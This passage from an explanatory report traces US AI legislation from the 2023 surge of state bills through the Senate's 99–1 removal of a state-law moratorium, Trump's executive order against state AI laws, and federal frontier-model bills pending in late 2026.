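States passed AI laws while Congress was still holding hearings. Legislators introduced over 440 percent more AI bills in 2023 than in 2022, according to Turner Lee and Malamud, who thought the resulting patchwork would confuse companies and consumers. Preemption would replace it with a single federal rule, so a developer could comply once instead of tracking dozens of legislatures. Even the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledged this advantage in principle (ARI, 2025). Trump also argued that a clutter of state rules was too risky for an industry racing China for AI superiority.

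The proposal that reached the Senate in 2025, however, did not contain a federal rule. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wanted the main Republican budget bill to include a moratorium on state AI regulation, initially for ten years. During negotiations, its supporters cut that to five years, exempted laws that apply generally rather than only to AI, and tied the moratorium to new federal money for broadband, according to LawAI, a research institute. Opponents could still say that Congress would remove most state laws aimed at AI without replacing them.

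Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium. Tech Policy Press' *Proposed Moratorium on US State AI Laws is Shortsighted and Ill-Conceived* cited their complaint that Congress had failed to set safeguards, and argued that states could respond to new harms faster. Blackburn, a Republican, said the moratorium could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives," according to Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*. She was willing to override state laws only after Congress had passed protections for children online and a privacy law.

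On July 1, 2025 (Hung, 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*), the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption in general. Blackburn objected to the order of events, and Jackson joked that a survey of the 99 senators might find 99 different reasons for their votes.

Ratnam may have left CQ Roll Call before the Senate voted, but the date he left is unknown. That October, his colleague Allison Mollenkamp's article *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* covered the safety and employment bills that members had introduced during the year, some after the moratorium failed.

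Trump then used an executive order to pressure the states. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome," and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered a problem, Fortune (2026) reported. He also threatened to withhold broadband and other grants. The White House said it would spare laws against fraud and laws protecting consumers and children. The order relied on lawsuits and threats to withhold grants because a president cannot repeal state laws, and the administration still asked Congress to preempt them.

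### Where the bills stood in late 2026

By September 2026, AI companies themselves were warning about the national security risks of their most advanced models, but neither party had agreed on a plan. Mollenkamp and Savannah Behrmann described the stalemate in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Johnson said the companies "can self-police," and Trump called the concern a "hoax." Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, rejected that word but also thought regulation should start with the industry.

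Several people from the earlier debates were still working on bills. Obernolte, the former task force chair, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted large developers to publish safety frameworks covering any catastrophic risk from their models. Their bill lost support among some safety advocates and Democrats because it would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted powerful models to have a "kill switch" and the Department of Homeland Security to be able to order shutdowns.

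In the Senate, Klobuchar was writing a bill with Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota, but they had not released it. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. She also wanted independent testing. John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, did not expect a vote during that work period.

The proposals were stronger by December, but none had become law. That month, *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compared Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and all would leave stronger state laws in force. The MONITOR Act, from Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require approval before companies release advanced models,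 similar to the licensing Altman suggested in 2023. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but it was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. This Congress ends in early January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.
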